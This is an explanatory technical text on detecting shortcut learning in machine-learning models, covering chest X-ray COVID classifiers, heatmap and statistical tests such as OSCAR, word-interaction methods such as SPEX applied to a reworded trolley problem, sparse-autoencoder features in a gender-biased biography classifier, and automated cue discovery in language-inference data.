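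The investigator compares each X-ray before and after the generator changes it. The generators made the lungs more opaque when adding COVID-19 and clearer when removing it, which matches what radiologists look for. They also added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. A heatmap could highlight the lungs whether or not the model is sound, but the generated X-ray shows what kind of change in the lungs separates the two classes. It can also show a new marker where the original had none, or a faint change across a whole border.

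The generators learned from the X-ray collections without access to the classifiers, so the features they changed may not be ones the classifiers use. To check, the researchers gave the altered X-rays to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. They concluded that the generators had altered most of the features the classifiers used, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the altered features together were enough to change the classification. Each generated X-ray could change both the lungs and the markings, so isolating the effect of one feature requires editing it alone, as in the marker swap.

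### How a shortcut can pass an external test

Suppose two hospitals both X-ray COVID-19 patients in isolation rooms, with the beam passing from front to back, and X-ray everyone else standing, with the beam passing from back to front. A network that detects only the beam's direction will do well at both hospitals. A shortcut helps on an external test only if the network can detect the feature in the new hospital's images and the feature is correlated with the disease there too.

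DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could classify X-rays from the other dataset by both patient sex and beam direction. Readers can check the second condition using their description of the four collections. The GitHub-COVID figures include its 96 X-rays without COVID-19.

| | GitHub-COVID | NIH (negative) | Valencia, positive | Valencia, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36% | 44% | 43% | 51% |
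| Front-to-back beam | 26% | 40% | 58% | 5% |
| Average age | 57.0 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |

Men are more common in both positive collections, so a network that associated men with COVID-19 would gain slightly on the external test, though sex alone gives an AUC of only 0.54 on the Valencia data. The direction of the beam and the patient's age are linked to COVID-19 in opposite ways in the two datasets, so the external test could expose a network that relied on them by giving it a lower score. Both datasets also share a difference in how patients were positioned, and the researchers had already shown with the shoulder test that positioning affects the network's output.

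They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. Their evidence is stronger for the performance that disappeared on the external test. For the performance that remained, they showed that shared shortcuts were available, but not how much the networks gained from them.

### Lungs and equipment in the same heatmap

In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) had data much closer to this in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*. They trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays, 8,337 of them positive, from 25 British hospitals.

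Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. In the new study, the best model scored 0.75 on held-out X-rays, 0.78 at a hospital trust in Leeds that had contributed no training data, and 0.71 on X-rays from Granada in Spain. The large gap between held-out and external scores disappeared, mostly because the held-out score was no longer inflated. The lower score in Granada is hard to interpret because British X-rays were labeled positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after it, while the window in Granada was only 24 hours either way.

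For correctly identified COVID-19 patients, the best model's heatmaps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A more detailed kind of heatmap also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. Equipment is a plausible shortcut because it indicates a very sick patient. The direction of the beam is another plausible shortcut, since it was front to back in 83% of the positive training X-rays and 65% of the negative ones. The model also produced more false positives on front-to-back X-rays.

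The model's errors are some evidence that it also used signs of the disease. In Granada, it missed 99% of infected patients whose X-rays looked normal to radiologists, 94% of mild cases, 70% of moderate cases and 33% of severe ones. All the Granada X-rays had the same beam direction and came from the same type of scanner, so neither can explain this pattern. Tubes visible in the X-rays still could, since patients with severe cases are more likely to have them.

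A highlighted tube is therefore a reason to run an experiment. Erasing the tube, or pasting it into an uninfected patient's X-ray, would show whether it changes the prediction. Testing the model on infected and uninfected patients who all have tubes would show whether it can tell them apart without relying on the tube's presence. Heatmaps of false positives would also help, because heatmaps of correct positive predictions can't show what happens when the equipment is present and the disease is not.

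*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) shows that an image's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts. Both properties are present in the lungs, so a heatmap could highlight the lungs even if the model relies on contrast or sharpness instead of signs of disease. The researchers built "shortcut detectives" to look for these properties in a dataset. To qualify, a detective for sharpness had to perform near chance on X-rays where sharpness was unrelated to COVID-19, and perfectly once the researchers had linked the two. The five network designs they tried scored between 0.49 and 0.56 on the first test and 1.00 on the second.

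Researchers often try to fix this problem by cropping the X-rays to the lungs. When Harkness and colleagues did this, the best model's AUC in Leeds fell from 0.78 to 0.77. They suggest it fell because the model could no longer use shortcuts such as annotations outside the lungs. But tubes and wires remained in view, false alarms on front-to-back X-rays increased, and the error rate among patients with other kinds of pneumonia rose from 40% to 51%.

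### A statistical test for a whole dataset

Interpreting heatmaps takes a lot of judgement, even after SpRAy has grouped them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test called OSCAR, which checks whether a model relies on the same parts of the image as a second model trained to recognise a suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex.

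Two models naturally share some regions, because both look at the chest and not the background. OSCAR therefore uses a third model as a reference, trained on the original task with data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the labels. The procedure divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions from most to least important in each picture, and takes each region's median rank over all pictures. This gives one list of ranks per model. With A for the model under test, B for the attribute model and C for the reference, the partial correlation is

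r(AB·C) = (r(AB) − r(AC) × r(BC)) / √((1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²))

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.8. If each has a correlation of 0.6 with the reference C, their partial correlation controlling for C is 0.69, so they share something that C does not explain. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with C, the partial correlation is −0.05, so C explains their apparent agreement.

To get a p-value, OSCAR shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as strong as the original. It also resamples the pictures 10,000 times to estimate a confidence interval. The shuffling treats regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring parts of a heatmap usually have similar values, so the p-values are probably too small.

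Achara and colleagues deliberately created shortcuts in three datasets by linking hair colour to gender in photographs of faces, fluid around the lungs to sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease to sex in brain scans. In the faces and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 training pictures contradicted the link. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As they added more pictures that contradicted the link, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces.

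OSCAR also distinguishes models that rely on an attribute from models that merely represent it. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the inner layers of one biased X-ray model with an AUC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.91. An auditor who checked only whether the models represented sex would have missed the difference between them.

OSCAR requires someone to name the suspected attribute and label it in the images, but not to mark the suspicious regions in advance. The images must also line up, so that a region covers roughly the same part of the body in each. Because the researchers created every shortcut themselves, the results do not show how often OSCAR would miss a naturally occurring one or raise a false alarm.

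### Several patterns from one attribute

Taking the median over all pictures can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. In August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues therefore calculated the partial correlation separately for each picture (*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*). They mapped how much each region contributed to that correlation, made a second map of agreement with the reference model, and used an algorithm to describe the maps as mixtures of eight recurring patterns. These "shortcut groups" are different spatial patterns of one named attribute. When the attribute was sex, for example, patterns in chest X-rays were concentrated around the breast shadow or in lower areas outside the lungs.

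The groups can help an auditor decide which pictures to inspect. The researchers learned the patterns and their error rates from half the test pictures and used them to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets and two network designs, the riskiest fifth contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors.

Masking the suspected regions gave less consistent results. In one chest X-ray model, accuracy differed by 41.4 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of sex and diagnosis. Masking each image's shortcut regions narrowed this gap by 11.8 points, while masking random regions narrowed it by an average of 2.1. With the other network design, masking the shortcut regions widened the gap by 3.2 points. Masking also widened the gap for both designs on tissue slides, where the suspected attribute was the medical centre. Differences in staining and scanners can affect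 a whole slide, so there may be no separate region to mask.

A more effective method reduced the influence of shortcut regions inside the network and strengthened the regions relevant to the task. Five rounds, which began with both changes and continued with only the reduction, narrowed the gap in the second chest X-ray model from 36.9 to 16.6 points and left accuracy almost unchanged.

The maps are easy to misread because a bright region can be one that both models barely use. A region's contribution is the product of two numbers, one for each model, which measure how much higher or lower the model ranks the region than the reference would predict. If both models rank a region unusually low, with values of −1.5 and −2, the product is +3, and the region appears bright.

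This method also tests one named attribute at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest first finding candidate attributes with software that searches for groups of pictures with many errors. Neither of their methods could have tested the GitHub–NIH networks for reliance on the source of the X-rays, because the reference model would need infected patients from both collections and the NIH collection has none.

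## A reworded trolley problem and interactions between words

In the trolley problem, a puzzle in ethics, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI language model, on a version with an easy answer. The trolley is heading away from the five people, and the bystander, who hasn't stretched, might get a strain from pulling the lever. The model had to reply "true" or "false" to the statement "You should not pull the lever". The right answer is "true", because pulling it would help no one and might cause an injury. The model answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

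To find out why, the researchers treated each word of the story as a feature, hid different sets of words, and measured how the model's preference for "true" over "false" changed. Single-word attributions from SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, linked most of the failure to the two uses of "trolley" and suggested that the sentence about stretching helped the model. The interaction analysis found a negative interaction among four words: both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Together, these words lowered the score for "true" by an amount that smaller combinations of them did not account for.

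Kang and colleagues point out that these words are typical of the original puzzle and suggest that the model may have overfitted to it. If so, the model gives the familiar answer to the familiar wording, regardless of the word "away". That would be a shortcut, because this wording presumably almost always comes with the original puzzle in training text.

### Testing the overfitting explanation

The interaction shows which words matter together, but it does not show that the model is recalling the original puzzle. A test to confirm this would keep the story's logic but change its vocabulary, for example by having a loose cart roll away from five people while the bystander stands beside a crank. If the model gets this version right, the wording was the problem, but if it still fails nine times in ten, it has some other difficulty.

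An investigator could also replace "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" with ordinary synonyms in every combination, giving eight versions including the original. Both uses of "trolley" would have to change together, because a story with a trolley and a cart seems to contain two vehicles. If the combination of words triggers the mistake, the error rate should be much higher with all three original words than with any one of them replaced.

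Simpler explanations also need testing. If the investigator changes "away from" to "towards", pulling the lever becomes reasonable, so a model that takes the direction into account should switch its answer. If the investigator instead changes the statement to "You should pull the lever", the right answer becomes "false". A model that merely tends to answer "false" would then be correct, and so might one that had misread "not".

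Kang and colleagues ran a cruder test on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, which answered correctly in 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. Many words in the sentence about stretching counted against the right answer, and the words "you haven't yet" had a significant three-way interaction. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though it gives a further reason not to pull the lever, so the sentence did mislead the model, as the explanation indicated. But the model still failed almost four times in five without it, so most of the error had another cause.

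### The H-statistic

The pneumonia model had pairwise terms that doctors could plot, but most models have no such terms, so researchers have to estimate interactions from the outputs. The H-statistic does this for a whole dataset. As the first section explained, it gives the share of a pair's joint variation that the two separate partial dependence curves fail to capture. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* also has a version that tests whether feature j interacts with anything at all:

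Hⱼ² = Σ (f − PDⱼ − PD₋ⱼ)² / Σ f²

Here f is the model's output, PD₋ⱼ is the partial dependence on every feature except j, and all three quantities have a mean of zero. For three features, the numerator starts with their joint partial dependence, subtracts that of each pair and adds back that of each single feature. The result is zero unless all three features interact together.

Each point on a partial dependence curve requires a prediction for every case in the dataset. For N cases and m features, scoring all the pairs takes about N² × m(m + 1)/2 predictions. With 150 cases and eight features, this is 810,000. Oh (2026) reports in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that a calculation of about this size took 110 seconds for a random forest. The one-feature version needs fewer predictions, about 2mN² for all the features, so an analyst can run it first to decide which pairs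 to check.

The H-statistic doesn't suit prompts, because it requires a table in which each column means the same thing in every row. The third word of one prompt doesn't correspond to the third word of another.

### Pairs and larger groups in a single prediction

The Shapley interaction index, introduced in the first section, shows how much more two features add together than separately. Let f(T) be the output when only the features in T are visible, and let t be the number of features in T. For features i and j,

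Iᵢⱼ = Σ [ t! (m − t − 2)! / (m − 1)! ] × [ f(T with i and j) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T) ]

The sum runs over all sets T of the other features, and the weights make every size of T count equally. For a larger group S with s members, the second bracket becomes

Δ(S, T) = Σ (−1)^(s − l) × f(T with L)

where L runs over all subsets of S and l is the number of features in L. For a group of four words, this combines 16 outputs.

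An exact calculation requires the model's output for every set of visible features, or 2^m outputs for m features. The trolley story has 47 words, so it has about 140 trillion masked versions, or copies with some words hidden. Faster exact methods exist for models built from decision trees, but they do not work on a language model.

The Shapley–Taylor index limits the explanation to groups of at most k features and makes all the scores add up to the change in output between the fully hidden and fully visible input. Its formula depends on the size of the group:

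- for a group smaller than k, the score is Δ(S, ∅), the interaction when everything else is hidden
- for a group of exactly k, the score is (k/m) × Σ Δ(S, T) / C(m − 1, t), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a

Groups of size k therefore absorb whatever the smaller groups leave unexplained. This index also needs all 2^m outputs for an exact answer.

Faith-Shap answers a different question: which scores, for groups of at most k features, best reproduce the outputs for all the masked versions? It finds the scores E that minimise

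Σ w(S) × [ f(S) − Σ E(T) ]², with w(S) = (m − 1) / [ C(m, s) × s × (m − s) ]

Here S is a set of visible features, s is its size, and the inner sum covers the empty set and all groups of at most k features within S. The fit must be exact when all features are hidden and when all are visible. Analysts can estimate Faith-Shap from a sample of masked versions, but the number of scores still grows roughly as m^k. For example, the trolley story has 1,081 pairs of words and 178,365 groups of four.

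These indices can give the same interaction opposite signs. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people in which one person alone produces nothing. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, because some pairs cooperate badly. With k = 2, Faith-Shap gives each pair −0.091, close to the actual effect of −0.1. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0 and Shapley–Taylor gives it +0.1, because both put a lot of weight on the special case of very small groups.

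*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* gives an example where the Shapley interaction index misleads in another way. Three features each add 1 to the output, and having all three present adds a bonus of c. Shapley–Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, while the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. Each feature's Shapley value is 1 + c/3, and subtracting half the score of each of its two pairs leaves the feature itself with 1 − c/6. This is negative when c is above 6, even though no feature ever lowers the output.

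### How SPEX finds interactions

SPEX, the method behind the trolley analysis, assumes that only a few of the possible interactions are large and searches for those. Kang and colleagues explain the method with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which hides that each word is negative without the other.

Suppose a model gives these scores for positive sentiment, with the other four words always visible. The numbers are invented.

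| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither "never" nor "fails" | 1 |
| Only "never" | −2 |
| Only "fails" | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

Adding either word first lowers the score by 3, and adding it second raises the score by 5, so each word has a Shapley value of 1. The interaction is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8.

SPEX describes such outputs with a Fourier expansion, which has one coefficient F(K) for every group of words K:

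f = Σ (−1)^(number of visible words in K) × F(K)

In the example, the coefficient is 0 for the empty group, −0.5 for each word alone and 2 for the pair. When both words are visible, the sum is 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 3. If the other four words have no effect, these three nonzero coefficients reproduce the scores of all 64 masked versions of the sentence. An expansion with few large coefficients is called sparse.

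SPEX first decides which words to hide in each query, and it chooses these masks in blocks. A Fourier transform of the outputs from one block sorts the coefficients into a fixed number of bins and gives the total for each bin. Because few coefficients are large, many bins should contain only one large coefficient. The total for such a bin shows the size of that coefficient but not which words it belongs to.

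SPEX identifies the words by querying the model again with shifted masks, which switch certain words between hidden and visible. A shift reverses the sign of a coefficient if it switches an odd number of the words in that coefficient's group. Suppose a bin's total is 2, and it becomes −2 when SPEX switches either "never" or "fails" alone but stays at 2 when it switches any other word. Then the coefficient must belong to the pair "never" and "fails".

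Switching one word at a time would take 900 shifts for a 900-word text. SPEX instead takes its shifts from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering digital messages from noisy signals. It then needs only about 50 shifts, and the code can correct some wrong signs.

In the last step, decoding, SPEX works out which group fits the signs in each bin, subtracts that group's coefficient wherever else it appears, and tries the remaining bins again. It sorts the coefficients into bins in three different ways, so two large coefficients that share a bin in one sorting will probably be separate in another. The result is a short formula that predicts the output for any mask, and the researcher reads the largest interactions from it.

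In the main experiments, SPEX needed 27,648 queries to explain a single answer for a text of 37 to 92 words, and 43,008 for a text of 974 to 1,992 words. The number of queries grows slowly with text length, but it is large even for short texts.

### ProxySPEX and fewer queries

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries about tenfold after noticing that important groups of words tend to contain smaller important groups. In film reviews and image captions, when they removed one feature from a group with a large coefficient, the remaining group also had a large coefficient more than 80% of the time. They checked this only on functions that SPEX had already reproduced well, so the pattern may hold less often in harder cases.

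Decision trees suit this structure because they split on one feature at a time, building large groups from smaller ones. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, queries the language model, and trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from which words are visible. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough for the reviews and captions.

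The trees did poorly on artificial functions that contained five-feature interactions but no smaller effects. A shortcut that works only when four particular words are present would not pose this problem, because its Fourier expansion has a coefficient of the same size for every subset of those words. A rule that depends on whether the number of visible words is odd or even would be much harder to find.

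Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of the trees, which may differ from those of the language model. Their method, ProxySHAP, can add a correction:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the difference between the model and the trees

ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and estimates the second from the same queries. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including some text datasets. But the correction gets noisier as groups get larger. For groups of k among m features, Thies and colleagues recommend the correction only if the number of queries is much greater than m^(k − 1). For four words out of 47, that means far more than 100,000 queries, so an analyst with a suspicious four-word interaction would do better to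 test the words directly.

### How much of the output the interactions explain

Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output for 10,000 new random masks per text. They report R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and a negative number is worse than always guessing the average. LIME, a common single-word method, fits a linear model to the masked outputs. The table gives Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor results for the largest groups the researchers could compute, which had at most four features.

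| Input | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Shap | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible | not feasible |
| Wikipedia questions, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.73 | not feasible |
| Wikipedia questions, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible | not feasible |

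SHAP scored below zero on reviews of more than 31 words, but this comparison is unfair because Shapley values divide up the full prediction and are not designed to predict the model's output on masked versions. A variant of Faith-Shap that gives all masked versions equal weight was about as accurate as SPEX on the shorter inputs, so SPEX's main advantage is that it can handle long inputs.

These results come from small models, DistilBERT for the reviews and Llama 3.2 3B for the questions. They also depend on interactions being sparse, and Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when they aren't. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence of sparsity, finding that the vast majority of interactions in the language models it examined were close to zero. But an R² of 0.63 leaves more than a third of the variation unexplained. The unexplained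 part could consist of many weak interactions, and a fault spread across them would not appear in the explanation.

### Interactions that training creates by accident

An odd interaction can exist in a model without being a serious fault. Oh generated data from formulas with eight features and known interactions, then trained random forests, boosted trees and neural networks on 3,000 cases each. Pairs of features that did not interact scored zero in the formulas, but in the trained models the highest score for such a pair was typically 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations of the output. An exact calculation for the tree models gave about 0.04, so sampling noise can't fully explain these scores. The models had learned small interactions that were not in the formulas.

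These interactions were usually too small to distort the rankings from the Shapley-based indices. Averaged over cases, those indices ranked the true pairs first for every formula with an interaction. The H-statistic also ranked them first for random forests, but only 54% of its top-ranked pairs were real for boosted trees and 15% for neural networks. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a similar failure, in which the H-statistic missed the one real interaction and was highest for two pairs of features that were not in the true formula.

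The H-statistic can be high for pairs of features that barely affect the output. One remedy is to check only important features. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes another, which is to create artificial datasets without interactions, train the same kind of model on each, and calculate the H-statistic each time to see how large it gets by chance. Nobody outside OpenAI could retrain GPT-4o mini in this way. An investigator could instead measure the same kind of interaction for many other groups of four words in the story, much as DeGrave and colleagues compared the X-ray markers with random patches. If many groups have interactions as large as the suspicious one, that interaction is weak evidence of a fault.

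### What a negative interaction means

Oh also shows that opposite rules can produce the same interaction value. Take two features that are each "yes" in half of all cases. Under the first rule, the output is 1 if either feature is "yes". When both are "yes", the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because either feature would have been enough without the other. Under the second rule, the output is 1 only if both are "yes". When the first is "yes" and the second is "no", the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, because the second feature blocks the first.

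In Oh's experiments, a procedure that used only a feature's own score and its interaction value never distinguished these two situations. A procedure that also measured the effect of all the other features identified each about three quarters of the time.

The negative interaction in the trolley story is ambiguous for the same reason. It involves four words, so its sign comes from a sum of 16 outputs, half added and half subtracted. The model might need all four words to recognise the puzzle, or it might need only two or three and respond unusually when the rest appear. Publishing the average output for each of the 16 combinations would show which explanation fits better.

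### Masked text is not ordinary text

A random mask hides about half the words, so most of the queries behind the trolley result contained around two dozen placeholders in a 47-word story, unlike anything a user would normally type. The statement about the lever always stayed visible, so the input still included "pull the lever" even when the masked story did not mention a lever. SPEX can describe the model's responses to these texts accurately and still describe poorly how it processes the complete story. High R² scores do not rule this out, because researchers calculate them on masked texts too.

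Tabular data with correlated features has a similar problem. Oh tried drawing replacement values from similar cases, which should be more realistic, but this made the method worse at finding the true interactions. The reworded versions of the trolley story avoid the problem because each one is ordinary English.

### Interactions that a sound model should have

Understanding language requires combining words, so most interactions in a language model are legitimate. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* applied its method to a network that judges film reviews. In a review promising that fans "won't be disappointed", the interaction between the negation and "disappointed" accounted for 78% of the total change in score. The paper argues that a network without such an interaction would need fixing.

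Some legitimate interactions look strange at first. In a review that began "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" had almost no effect by itself but interacted strongly with "crisp". The researchers attributed this to the model giving "crisp" more weight because it came at the start of the review. Kang and colleagues found a strong negative interaction between "A" and "trolley" in Llama 3.2 3B. This interaction could also reflect position, since "A" followed by "trolley" may mark the opening of a familiar puzzle, but only an experiment could show this.

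SPEX kept about 150 coefficients on average for reviews of 32 to 63 words. Anyone who searches that many for something suspicious will probably find it, which is another reason to write down the expected interactions beforehand. In the trolley story, the answer depends on the direction of travel, so "away" should interact strongly with "trolley" and "people". The absence of that interaction would be better evidence of a fault than an unusual interaction among four other words, because any sound reading of the story requires it.

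### Interaction analysis in 2026

Researchers are still developing these methods. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* uses interactions to study supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model further on example answers. It lists SPEX and ProxySPEX among the tools that make this analysis practical for large models. Thies and colleagues used 2,048 queries to explain how SigLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, related parts of a picture to words.

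*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (November 2026) is more cautious about what people can learn from the output. It credits SPEX with predicting model outputs better than single-feature methods but finds a "persistent semantic gap" between the interactions and what they mean to a reader. Kang and colleagues had checked SPEX against sentences that people marked as necessary for answering questions about Wikipedia articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. The assessment objects that people marked only which sentences were necessary, not how they should combine, so the match does not confirm the interaction.

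Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This means each masked query takes more compute, and the answer can vary with the reasoning the model produces, so an investigator may need several runs per mask. Testing a specific suspicion directly takes far fewer queries. Running the eight reworded trolley stories 100 times each would take 800 queries, compared with the 27,648 that SPEX used for a text of that length.

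## Job biographies and gender features inside a language model

Hiding words from a language model shows which words affect its answer, alone or in combination, but not how the model represents them. For example, a model may convert "she", "her" and "née" into a single internal signal that a text is about a woman. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks call these learned signals features, although they are not inputs.

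Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, examined the features used by a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data. Switching off the features that a person judged irrelevant to the job raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%.

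### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers. Many of these numbers have no clear meaning when studied one at a time. For example, one that influenced the biography classifier was positive for words starting with a capital letter and negative for many other words with nothing obvious in common.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features chosen from a large stock:

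x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + ε

Here x is the original list and b is a fixed starting point. Each v is a feature's direction, a list as long as x, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The error ε is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Training makes the following sum as small as possible, where λ sets how heavily to penalise activity:

size of ε + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

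Suppose x is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can represent x exactly as 3 of the first plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third. The strengths add up to 7 with two active features and 5 with one, so the penalty is lower when only the third feature is active.

Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a small public language model. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there are numbers in x. In the main stream that carries information through the layers, an average of 54 to 108 features were active at once, depending on the layer. The errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variation in x.

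This training does not specify what the autoencoder's features mean, so a person has to label each one by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which words become more or less likely when it is switched off.

### Switching off the gender features

The biography classifier was a logistic regression on the activity of one of Pythia's last layers. To find the features behind its predictions, Marks and colleagues measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right profession. A feature's effect is the loss with the feature set to zero minus the ordinary loss. An exact calculation would need a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it:

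effect ≈ (0 − f) × (average slope of the loss with respect to f)

They averaged the slope of the loss over ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero. If a feature has a strength of 4 and the slope averages −0.05, switching it off should raise the loss by about 0.2. The chest X-ray heatmaps came from a similar calculation, applied to pixels instead of internal features.

The researchers read through the 67 features with effects above the chosen cutoff and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on words about women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to output "husband" and "née". The features they kept included one for nursing words such as "RN".

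The table shows accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender score is the share of people whose predicted job is the one that went with their gender in training. A perfect classifier of professions would have a gender score of 50%.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
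| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Built on 20 job-related keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equal in size, the first two columns are enough to calculate the classifier's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar combinations. Accuracy on the familiar ones, male professors and female nurses, is the profession score plus the gender score minus 50. The original classifier was about 99% accurate on these and about 25% accurate on female professors and male nurses. Switching off the features lowered accuracy on the familiar combinations to about 93% and raised it on the unfamiliar ones to about 85%.

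The retraining used the same biased biographies as before, in which gender perfectly predicted the label, so it could have restored the shortcut. Instead, the gender score fell slightly, which suggests that the remaining features carried little usable information about gender. The retrained classifier almost matches the one trained on balanced data, except on the worst group.

Most methods for correcting image classifiers need examples that contradict the shortcut, such as a horse photograph without a source tag. Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove by human judgement, without such examples. To check that judgement, they also used balanced labels to pick the 55 features that contributed most to the gender score. Removing those features gave the same profession accuracy as removing the ones chosen by a person, 88.5%. They could interpret almost none of the neurons, so for the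 neuron row in the table they used balanced labels to choose which to remove.

The features in this experiment were easier than most for people to judge, because the investigators had planted the shortcut themselves and a pronoun is clearly irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A feature for a particular writing style or source of text would be harder to judge, just as doctors could not say whether risk should jump at 86. The experiment also used Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with a faster way of choosing features, a linear classifier penalised for using many of them. This method reaches similar accuracy with fewer features and saves the most time on large models.

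### Cues that fit in a line of code

A shortcut in text may be simple enough to find without examining the model's internals. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model read training examples without their labels and suggest recurring patterns that should not decide the answer. Each suggestion comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any text, for example by checking whether it contains "never" or "not". A program can then count how often each pattern occurs with each label.

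Their main dataset, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences, and a model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The language model suggested 625 cues. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code, tested the rest on two separate parts of the data, and kept the ten that scored best. Several were already known to researchers. For example, pairs that share many words tend to be labeled "implies", and pairs with a negation in the second sentence tend to be labeled "contradicts".

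These are spurious correlations in the data, and a model may or may not rely on them. The screening test therefore looks at cases where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. For negation, these are the pairs that contain a negation and are not contradictions. As with a moon moved to a star's corner, the shortcut and the right answer now give different predictions. Let r₁ be the share of these n₁ pairs that the model wrongly labels "contradicts", r₀ the share among n₀ pairs without the cue, and r the share in both groups together. The test statistic is

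z = (r₁ − r₀) / √( r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

If the model makes this mistake on 120 of 1,000 pairs with the cue and 60 of 1,000 without it, z is about 4.7, far larger than chance would normally produce.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the test to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, and all ten cues passed for both. But pairs with a negation may differ from other pairs in many ways, and some other difference could cause the mistakes. The next step is a confirming test. GPT-4o rewrites an example with as few changes as possible so that the cue disappears and the relation between the sentences stays the same. The line of code verifies that the cue is gone, and a model from another company checks the meaning. The effect is the average change in the probability of the associated label:

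Δp = p(label | rewritten pair) − p(label | original pair)

A cue counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability by more than three percentage points and the change is statistically significant. Nine cues met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table gives five of the ten. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high with the cue as without it.

| Cue | Associated label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
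|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Implies | 3.5 | 15.0 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.3 | 11.1 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 7.9 | confirmed | confirmed |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 10.1 | confirmed | no |
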